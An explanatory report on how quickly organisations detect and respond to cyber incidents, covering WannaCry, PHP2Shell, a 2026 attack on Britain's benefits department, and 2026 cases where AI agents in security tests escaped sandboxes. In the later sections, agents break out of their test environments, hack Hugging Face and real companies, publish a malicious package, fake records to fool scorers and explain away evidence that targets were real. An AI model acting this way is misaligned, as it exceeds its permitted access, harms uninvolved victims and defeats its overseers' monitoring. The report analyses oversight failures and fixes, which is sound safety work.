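Detection and notification together took 4 hours and 42 minutes, from the first look-ups to the call at 13:06. They may have taken longer, because Kaspersky, an antivirus company, thought the worm might have started to spread on the Thursday. NHS England then took nearly three hours to declare a major incident. By the National Audit Office's timeline, it took 5 hours and 39 minutes from the first notice to settle who was in charge, although Smart says NHS England was coordinating the response from 16:00.

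The health department had a plan for a cyber-attack but had never tested it locally. Hospitals didn't know whom to tell, so they rang NHS England, NHS Digital or the local police. Many had lost their email or switched it off as a precaution, and staff passed on news over WhatsApp from their own phones.

This delay caused a kind of harm that the doubling model leaves out. Of the 80 trusts that reported disruption, 46 reported no infection. Some had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because no central advice had reached them in time, and their staff went back to pen and paper. Others lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. Shutting down was sensible for a hospital that knew only that others were under attack, but earlier advice might have let some block the worm at the firewall and keep working.

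### An off switch nobody knew about

The researcher was Marcus Hutchins, who tells the story in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He was supposed to be on holiday that week, but at about 10:00 he checked the UK's platform for sharing cyber threats and saw a few routine posts about ransomware. When he got back from lunch at about 14:30, the platform was full of reports from NHS organisations across the country. He got a copy of the worm from a fellow researcher, ran it on a test machine and saw it contact an address that nobody owned.

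Hutchins registered the address at once, as he had done with several thousand others, so that infected machines would connect to his server and he could count them. Silicon UK's *WannaCry can be stopped but its impact has been felt worldwide* puts the registration at about 16:30. WannaCry encrypted a machine only if the address failed to answer, so once it answered, new copies of the worm quit.

For at least two hours, nobody realised that registering the address had stopped the worm from encrypting files. After 18:23 a colleague wrongly told Hutchins that the registration had triggered the encryption. Another researcher then posted that it had prevented it. Hutchins checked by blocking the address on his test machine, and the worm encrypted the machine, which confirmed that the registration had worked. The National Audit Office says the kill switch was activated in the evening, which fits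 the time of this discovery better than the time of the registration.

Hutchins told TechCentral that he saw 5,000 or 6,000 machines connect as soon as he registered the address and 200,000 within an hour. Kryptos Logic, the company he worked for, estimates in *WannaCry* (2017) that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand machines before the registration and reached another two to three million afterwards without encrypting them. The second figure depends on guesses about how often people restart their computers, and the company stood to benefit from a high estimate. Even so, registering the address clearly prevented a great deal of damage.

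A standing channel helped. Hutchins credited the NCSC's threat-sharing programme with the information he needed to identify the malware. As with the airport hotline of 2001, someone reading the reports could act without asking anyone. But the response depended on Hutchins choosing to check the platform during his week off. Anyone who had examined the worm at 13:06 could have registered the address up to three and a half hours earlier.

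The switch also needed protection, because attackers flooded Hutchins's server with traffic over the following days, and the worm would have started encrypting again if the server had failed. Kryptos Logic adds that some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked the address, presumably because it looked malicious. On those networks, the block would have turned the encryption back on, even though blocking every address that malware contacts sounds like a safe decision to delegate to a machine.

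### What was left for COBR

The home secretary, Amber Rudd, chaired COBR on the afternoon of Saturday 13 May. A newspaper's live blog, archived by News Sniffer, reported the outcome at 16:19, so the meeting began between 23 and 27 hours after NHS England's emergency team first heard of the attack. Officials may have met earlier without announcing it. On 7 July 2005, a minister was chairing COBR within 70 minutes of the first explosions.

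Rudd said afterwards that the attack had hit 48 trusts and that all but six were back to normal, according to the BBC's *NHS 'robust' after cyber-attack*. The live blog also reports her saying that every accident and emergency department was operating as normal. But according to Smart's review, five trusts were diverting some emergency patients that day. The count of affected trusts later rose to at least 80. After a day, ministers evidently still did not have an accurate picture.

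New encryption had stopped by then, so the remaining decisions were about dealing with the consequences, such as where to send ambulances and which hospitals most needed engineers. In *Cyber attack* (2017), NHS England reported that weekend that it was working with 47 infected organisations that provided urgent care, seven of which had asked for extra support. It also told patients to attend their appointments unless they heard otherwise.

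Most GP surgeries had closed for the weekend, and officials feared a fresh wave of infections when staff turned on their computers on Monday morning. By Sunday evening 3,486 practices had installed Microsoft's fix, fewer than half of all practices. Many others needed a visit from an engineer. Scanners and blood-testing machines were harder to repair because their manufacturers controlled the software. On Sunday officials were still asking trusts which devices the worm had infected, and they eventually counted 1,220.

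The NHS was responsible for most of this work and did not need the Cabinet's authority to do it. COBR could gather information from outside the health service, and after the attack it got a response from every local authority in England. None reported an infection, though some had disconnected from the NHS network as a precaution.

An earlier COBR meeting could have helped hospitals by getting advice to them sooner, but NHS Digital did not need a meeting to send that advice. The NHS estimated that it cancelled about 19,000 appointments in the week of the attack. Faster notification within the health service would probably have saved more of them than an earlier COBR meeting.

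### Slammer and NotPetya

WannaCry took hours to spread, which gave people some chance to react. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) says that the Slammer worm of January 2003 infected almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. Slammer's infections at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, a single copy would have become 75,000 in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds, but the worm's own traffic clogged the networks it was using and slowed it down.

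The useful defences were those already in place, such as a firewall that blocked the worm's traffic or the fix that Microsoft had released six months earlier. Slammer did not alter files, and restarting a machine removed it from memory.

NotPetya spread fast and did permanent damage. It struck on 27 June 2017, 46 days after WannaCry, mainly in Ukraine and in companies with offices there. It used the same Windows flaws but also collected passwords from the machines it infected, so it could spread from a single unpatched computer to patched ones. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that it took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back, and it had no web address that a researcher could register to stop it.

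Smart told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that some multinational companies had to rebuild all their IT from scratch. The NHS avoided this. Rob Shaw of NHS Digital told the same hearing that repairs made after WannaCry had also protected the NHS from Bad Rabbit, another attack on the same flaws. Those repairs may have helped against NotPetya too, but the NHS may also have been lucky, since NotPetya first spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software that British hospitals had no reason to use.

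A response within 45 seconds would have to be automatic and run on the victim's own network. A company can divide its network in advance so that an infection in one office can't reach the others, or let a machine cut the links when it detects an infection. Governments can encourage or require such measures, but once NotPetya had reached a company, no outside official could have intervened.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

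PHP is the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026, warnings spread about two critical flaws in it, which researchers called PHP2Shell. Either flaw could let an attacker run malicious code on a web server without logging in. Unlike in 2017, governments and companies had warning before any wave of successful attacks. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

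*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about part of the problem well before it became public. As with SolarWinds, the longest delay came after somebody had noticed something.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, 21:57 UTC | A first suspicious request reaches the decoys of OffSeq, a security firm |
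| Before the patches | Technical details leak |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | Scheduled time for PHP's emergency patches |
| By 26 October | Attacks succeed against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers |

It is uncertain exactly when the leak happened. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, places it before the 21 October release (*PHP2Shell Exploitation*, 2026). Amazon said the 17 October attempt came before public disclosure, so at least one attacker may not have needed the leak. Arghire reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out (*PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026).

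The leak put PHP's maintainers in a difficult position. They had told the public when to expect the patches, but explaining how to block an attack before then could have taught more people how to carry one out. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a core developer, Gina Peter Banyard, who responded to one proposed stopgap by saying that the only remedy was to patch, and added, "I sadly know too much." Until 14:00 UTC, then, the only reliable precaution was to take a site offline.

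Many site owners temporarily limited access to their sites without waiting for a government. They included the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). The security firm Malwarebytes was advising others to consider doing the same. Operators could reverse these containment decisions once they had patched.

### Did mass exploitation follow?

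There were certainly many attempts. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, describes "mass activity" soon after the release on 21 October. But many of the sensors that count attempts cannot detect whether an attempt succeeded. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) recorded requests from nine internet addresses in about 48 hours, 269 of them from one address, to decoys that could not be taken over.

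The best evidence of success comes from SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Ferreira wrote in a headline on 4 November that the exploit was ravaging servers. On 3 December, however, Irei asked whether the security industry had overreacted, so mass exploitation had probably not occurred by then. Intruders who broke in quietly and left a back door could still be undiscovered, as they were for months at SolarWinds' customers.

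The low number of victims doesn't show that the site owners were wrong to act, because their precautions may be part of the reason for it, along with quick patching and the possible difficulty of making the attack work. They made the decision on 20 and 21 October, when they knew that the details had leaked but had no patch to install. A few hours offline did the BBC little harm. It would have done much more harm to a hospital's booking system or an emergency service, and an official ordering every PHP site to close would have had to shut those down too.

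### Orders and deadlines for fixing flaws

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has two ways to make other agencies deal with a dangerous flaw without a committee meeting. Both apply only to civilian federal agencies, so neither could have forced the NHS, a bank or most websites that run on PHP to act.

An emergency directive orders agencies to act against a particular threat, like the one of December 2020 to disconnect SolarWinds' software. An official has to decide whether to issue each one. For example, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows servers on 14 July 2020. CISA issued Emergency Directive 20-03 two days later, giving agencies until the following afternoon to protect the affected servers.

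A binding deadline comes closer to a pre-delegated decision. In November 2021, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 22-01 set up a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A flaw is listed if it has an official identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Every agency must then fix it by a set date. The standard deadlines were two weeks for recent flaws and six months for those with identifiers from before 2021, and CISA could shorten them for grave risks. In July 2025 it gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix's remote-access equipment.

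The trigger and the action are fixed beforehand, although someone at CISA still has to judge whether the evidence is reliable. There is also a built-in delay, because the trigger requires an attack to have happened. This keeps agencies from having to rush to fix thousands of flaws that nobody will ever use, but it does not protect the first victims.

### Two weeks against ninety minutes

Attackers now often start well before such a deadline expires. On 17 July 2026 WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site with a single anonymous request. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attacks began about 90 minutes later, a figure from Patchstack, which sells protection for WordPress sites. A two-week deadline is 224 times as long as that, and a one-day deadline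 is 16 times as long.

Releasing a patch can prompt attacks, because attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed. But attackers exploited PHP2Shell before its patch was released, by about four days according to Amazon and 16 hours according to OffSeq, so no deadline for installing the patch could have prevented the first attacks.

These are well-known cases that security companies had reason to publicise, so they are weak evidence about the average flaw. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, found in older data that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. That data excludes flaws that attackers never exploited, which are the majority.

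The first attack is also a poor measure of when most of the harm occurs. WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and a much slower deadline would have stopped most of it. NHS Digital had sent hospitals an alert about the flaw in late April 2017, after BT warned of a specific threat, but it could only advise them to patch. Smart dates the alert to 25 April. A binding two-week deadline from that day would have expired on 9 May, three days before the worm arrived. The National Audit Office gives 28 April, and on that date the deadline would have fallen on the day of the attack itself. (Under CISA's rules a warning might not have been enough to start the clock, since the trigger is actual exploitation.)

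Hospitals would have struggled to comply. Smart told MPs that his previous hospital trust had more than 10,000 PCs and other devices, and that an update could interfere with software that patients' care depended on. CISA says to disconnect machines that can't be fixed from the network, and NHS Digital gave the same advice for old scanners. But a disconnected scanner can't send its images to a doctor elsewhere.

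Installing every patch automatically would meet any deadline and is probably the best policy for many small websites. But it removes the chance to test before installation, as CrowdStrike's customers found in 2024.

MalwareTech argues in a 2026 essay that the industry worries too much about reaction speed. Fast automated attacks are decades old, the essay notes, and the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988. Most of the delay inside companies comes after the alarm, when departments can take days to decide what to do. Intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine, according to CrowdStrike. MalwareTech would therefore spend money on basic precautions, such as limiting what a stolen password can open, before buying AI to read alerts faster.

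The events of October 2026 complicate that advice but don't refute it. Basic precautions would have limited the damage from a PHP server that attackers had taken over. But AI tools helped find the flaws. If they keep finding critical flaws in widely used software, operators will face more days like 21 October, when they have to choose between staying online and going offline until a patch is available.

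## AI agents that entered real systems during tests in 2026

In several tests during 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems without a human attacker directing them. AI developers and their partners had given the agents security exercises, and the agents went onto the internet, outside the exercises, while trying to complete them. In some cases the developer did not find out for months.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

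In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no direct internet access. They ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, because ExploitGym is meant to measure a model's full ability. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of them probably impossible. Agents stuck on these 198 began looking for ways to cheat.

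The agents got out through a server that supplied them with software packages. They also used it as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gives the times in its technical report.

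| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through the package server, and an internal team notices some forbidden access around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to the test, but they let the run continue |
| 5 July | After the server crashes, staff find that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
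| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract confidential data from Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the test |
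| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Press reports, such as Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, said that OpenAI took a week to realise its agents were responsible. That is right if the week is counted from the end of the intrusion on 13 July. OpenAI worked out whose agents were responsible on 20 July, nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, twelve days after the agents reached the internet on 8 July, and 55 days after agents first got out through the package server in May. OpenAI trained the model that drove the attack while agents had access to that way out and to an earlier message board.

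OpenAI discovered its own role in the attack almost by accident. After reading Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted the company on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, while cleaning up after the alert, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this detail from OpenAI's conference talk on the incident.

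Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner, though exactly when is unclear. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the attack "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. By that account, if the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face detected it on 11 July, the first day of the attack, which was in the previous week.

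The company used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they did not distinguish between investigating an attack and carrying one out. The company then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

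### Alerts that did not lead to a stop

About 11.7 days passed between the escape on 8 July and the first stop on 19 July. The 5 hours and 34 minutes after the final alert made up only 2% of that time. By this measure, nearly all the delay was in detection, but some OpenAI staff had known for weeks that something was wrong.

On 27 June the people on call received a genuine alert, traced it to the right test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped. When the server crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the board or did not grasp why it mattered. As at the Federal Aviation Administration in 2001, information within the organization had not reached the people who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the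 company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Missing a sign is a failure of detection, whereas letting the run continue on 27 June was a failure of assessment, like the Justice Department's abandoned inquiry into SolarWinds.

After the crash, staff paused the hacking tests, rebuilt the server and blocked the routes the agents had used. They resumed the tests on 7 July. By six minutes past midnight the agents were on the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board. The pause had stopped the agents, but nobody had dealt with the cause of their behaviour. When agents had impossible tasks, they kept looking for a way around them.

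In the hours after the alert of 19 July, before staff began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of a machine that the package server ran on and created an administrator account for themselves. One agent completed its assigned exercise at 17:34, three minutes before the stop began.

Shutting down the models themselves took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, but then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. Finding that version took ten days from the alert, even though it was running on OpenAI's own computers.

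### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on Thursday 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. The company stopped all its hacking tests that day, after finding signs that its model Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

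In each case, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions stated that it had no internet connection, but an outside partner's test environment had one by mistake.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so before the registry's own security system removed it.
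- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The first search missed a fourth incident. In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found more test runs with internet access. The fourth incident was among them, a January run involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

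The detection delay was therefore at least twelve weeks for the April incident and at least six months for the January one. A competitor's announcement and then an outside investigation prompted the discoveries. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's quick assessment was also too mild. On 30 July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, because Claude had written that it believed everything was simulated. A committee meeting on 31 July would have worked from that account. After several more weeks of work, Anthropic concluded that Claude had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model claimed to believe. When it re-ran parts of the research model's test,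 the model usually went on attacking, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck.

### The AI Security Institute's test

Between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the limits of a test run by the AI Security Institute. The incident overlapped with Anthropic's review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5 and dates the institute's announcement to 4 August. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

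The test therefore went wrong one day after Anthropic found that the same model had attacked real systems. Anthropic says it notified its testing partner and the victims on 27 July, but does not mention the institute. The two may have spoken privately. If they did not, a call on 24 July could have led the institute to postpone the test or watch it more closely. Among the AI incidents of 2026, this is the strongest argument for a standing channel, because a warning could have arrived before the harm. However, Anthropic then thought the earlier test's settings had caused the problem, so its warning might have seemed irrelevant to a test that deliberately allowed internet access.

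| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three | Anthropic's fourth | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents act | 8 to 19 July | from April | January | 25 to 28 July |
| Operator detects it | 19 July | 23 to 24 July | August | 28 July |
| Operator links it to its own agents | 20 July | 23 to 24 July | August | 28 July |
| Stop | from 19 July | all hacking tests stopped 23 July | run already over | 28 July |
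| Victims told | 20 July | from 27 July | by September | date not published |
| Government told | by the victim, by 16 July | no notice mentioned | no notice mentioned | part of government |
| Public told | 21 July | 30 July | September | 4 August |

Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count includes much more than break-ins, but it suggests that the break-ins were not isolated cases.

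### What a committee could have done

COBR officials gathered within 40 minutes of the first explosions in 2005, and the home secretary chaired a meeting about a day after the NHS reported WannaCry. Either interval is short compared with the delay at OpenAI, which lasted over eleven days, and very short compared with the delays at Anthropic. Convening faster would have made almost no difference, because for most of that time nobody knew there was an incident to discuss.

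The US government learned of the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI understood its own part in it. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and Fox Business relayed a report that the FBI was among the agencies told. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported on 23 July that the FBI declined to comment, so the public does not know what the FBI did with the information. On 16 July, Hugging Face could say that AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know which model they ran on or whether a criminal had launched them.

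A committee meeting that day would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended three days earlier. The committee could still have asked every large AI developer to check its recent tests. OpenAI and Hugging Face already had the evidence needed to find the source. OpenAI had the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face's investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's package server. Once the two companies shared what they knew, they found the link within a day. If somebody had asked OpenAI on 17 July to check its tests, it might have stopped this one two days sooner, before its agents took over more of OpenAI's systems. As with SolarWinds, the benefit would have come from comparing cases, which an agency's technical staff could do without ministers or Cabinet members.

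OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's account of 30 July both describe notifying affected companies, but neither mentions notifying a government. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI, requesting a briefing and criticising its apparent failure to detect the agents in real time.

Another case left a public authority waiting. In July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The Business Times and other outlets reported in October that the tip had taken two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable". A false tip does little damage if nobody acts on it, but it could send detectives after an innocent person, and only the company knew this one had come from a machine.

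### Quiet incidents and spreading ones

These incidents did little damage and ended by themselves, so we may learn little from them about an incident that spreads. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or software. In each of Anthropic's incidents, agents worked alone on their assigned task, in runs of 10 to 34 hours. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

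A spreading incident would probably also be noticed faster. WannaCry shut down hospital computers, and hospitals reported it within hours. OpenAI's agents had controlled the package server for over a week before they overloaded it, and staff opened an investigation within a day of the overload. Detection delays of weeks or months therefore apply to incidents in which everything keeps working, and don't predict how long an attack that breaks things would go unnoticed.

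But an incident can stay quiet for a long time before it becomes destructive. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They used that access to look for help with a test. An agent with a different aim could have used it to destroy data or plant malicious code in files that other developers download. By the time anyone noticed the damage, the intruder would have had a head start of several days.

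The incidents also spread in limited ways. The message board had more than 50 participants within hours of its first message, and hundreds by the third day. Its growth had a ceiling because OpenAI had launched all the agents itself and they did not copy themselves onto other people's computers. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published reached strangers' machines, about 15 in an hour. It did not copy itself either, so the number of victims would not have kept doubling as it can with a worm. The registry's automatic removal system kept that number low, although it had no information that an AI had written the package. Anthropic's staff did not learn of the package until their review in July.

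Detection could be harder still if an agent tried to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, left by agents trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors rely on, and it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases.

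The incidents are thus weak evidence about how fast an AI attack could spread, but much stronger evidence about how well developers were watching their own tests. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records, and only after the runs had finished. It would have reviewed the records in the same way if one of the agents had been spreading.

### The new automatic stops

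Both companies have since tried to detect problems sooner and decide faster whether to stop. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions to all work in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

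The new rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false before continuing, and it was not false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. With half an hour each for the notification and the check, a pause should follow within about an hour of the first warning, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July.

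Anthropic's new classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person. The company has fully delegated this decision about its own system in advance. A false alarm does little harm, because the company can usually run the test again.

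Ending the run automatically also avoids the risk that a busy person dismisses a correct warning. On-call staff at OpenAI dismissed one in June, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks. People still decide when a test can restart, and OpenAI got that decision wrong on 7 July.

The evidence that the new monitors work comes mostly from replaying old incidents. Anthropic reports that its live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its cases. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. The companies also knew what they were looking for in these checks. Agents in the next incident may do something that neither company has thought to test for, as OpenAI's did when they used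 folder names as a message board.

Some tests need internet access, as the AI Security Institute's did. In those tests, the monitor has to check whether each action is within the limits of the exercise, because going online is not in itself a reason to stop the run. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state those limits in the instructions, give them to a monitor as well, and have it end any run that crosses them. When a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic plans to work out with the testers whether such a monitor can reliably stop a run in time.

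## The attack on Britain's benefits department and the plans for AI-agent incidents

In late November 2026 somebody attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Britain's state pension and most of its working-age benefits. The department took down several online services overnight and kept some down for at least six days. Unlike the summer's break-ins, this was not a test that had gone wrong. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the attackers had used AI. Six weeks earlier, his government had announced that it was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

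### From Thursday night to the following week

Accounts differ on which day the attack began. ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the department first detected it on the night of Thursday 26 November. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) also says the services went offline on Thursday. But in a written answer to an MP, *Department for Work and Pensions* (Snowden and Greenwood, 2026), the minister Lilian Greenwood described the incident as happening "on Friday".

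These accounts are compatible if staff noticed something late on Thursday and disconnected the services during the night. The first public notice, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026), appeared at 08:11 on Friday. By then the department had taken the services offline and was working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which coordinates the response to cyber incidents across departments.

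| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 26 November, evening or night | The department detects suspicious activity |
| Friday 27 November, by 08:11 | It has taken services offline and announces a "cyber incident" |
| Saturday 28 November | It confirms a deliberate attack |
| Monday 30 November | Burnham tells MPs that the attackers used AI |
| Wednesday 2 December | Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, is back online |
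| Thursday 3 December | Some other services are still unavailable |

If "evening" means after 18:00, the department took at most about 14 hours from detection to shutdown, and perhaps much less. It has not said when the intruders got in, so nobody outside government can work out the detection delay or the full decision latency. Burnham spoke only of what officials saw "when the attack became apparent". In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders had been inside some networks for months before they were discovered.

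The department also disconnected the services before it had finished its assessment. It confirmed only on Saturday, at least a day later, that it had been deliberately attacked. Disconnection was a reversible precaution, like the grounding of every plane in 2001, so the department did not have to wait until it knew the cause.

### Who took the services offline

The department decided on the shutdown itself. It ran the systems, so it could disconnect them without anyone else's authority. In a second written answer, *Department for Work and Pensions* (Davies and Greenwood, 2026), dated 7 December, Greenwood said that the department had followed "well-rehearsed plans" and that the shutdown was part of a planned response to such incidents.

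This resembles a pre-delegated decision, since the department had prepared and practised the action. Whether it fully qualifies depends on details that are not public. Greenwood did not describe the trigger or name the person who gave the order. The plan may have let a duty manager act alone, or required a call to a senior official or a minister in the middle of the night.

No public source reports a COBR meeting over the attack. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), in which the Prime Minister's Office sets out Burnham's response, does not mention one. COBR could have met unannounced, but a meeting on Friday morning would have been too late to affect the shutdown. COBR may also have had little to coordinate, since Downing Street said on Friday that it had no evidence of an attack on other departments.

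Burnham had three things left to order, and he announced them on the Monday:

- an urgent investigation into the cause
- an expert-led review at the DWP, to find lessons for the rest of government
- a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, which the cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service, would commission

Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, points out that it is unclear how the investigation differs from what normally follows an attack on the government. The review of all departments most needed the prime minister's authority. It may help against the next attack, but Burnham announced it more than three days after detection, too late to find out quickly whether the same intruders were in other departments. Technical staff could have asked other departments on Thursday night to look for the same signs, without waiting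 for ministers. The government has not said whether they did.

The department handled most of the consequences itself. It put 600 extra staff on its phone lines from Monday 30 November, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a digest of press coverage that credits the BBC and the Guardian for this point. The department also told people that it could backdate new claims once the services returned.

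### What the shutdown cost

The shutdown locked all 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants out of their journals, the online accounts they use to deal with the department. But the department's roughly 2.5 million daily payments continued, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). This limited the harm more than anything else. Insiders told the Guardian that the department would have sent Friday's payments earlier in the week, so it had some time before any fault in the payment process would reach claimants.

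Other tasks did depend on the websites. Self-employed claimants had to make their monthly earnings reports at a jobcentre or wait for a case manager to ring them. People could not apply online for Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit) or use Tell Us Once, a service for reporting a death to several parts of government at once. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* covered missing payments, scams and how to avoid sanctions, which are benefit cuts for people who miss a required task.

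The department promised that nobody would lose money over things they could not do while it was offline, according to Peters (2026), in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*. That promise does not cover the time people spent on the phone or travelling to a jobcentre. On 3 December Greenwood said the department had not estimated its own costs.

A precautionary shutdown is worthwhile if

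p × D > C

where p is the chance that it prevents a theft of data, D is the harm the theft would do and C is the cost of the shutdown. All three are unknown here, but invented figures show how the balance changes over time. Suppose that a day without access costs each claimant £1 in time and trouble, and that a theft would do £50 of harm to each. One day offline then costs £8.4 million, against a possible loss of £420 million, so the shutdown pays off if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing the theft. After five days the cost is £42 million and the required chance is 10%.

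On these assumptions, disconnecting the services on the first night was an easy decision, since few people claim benefits at midnight and the department knew almost nothing about the intruders. Keeping the services offline on the fourth or fifth day needed a better reason. The department may well have had one, because reconnecting a system with an intruder still inside would have wasted the effort, but it has not published how it decided when each service was safe.

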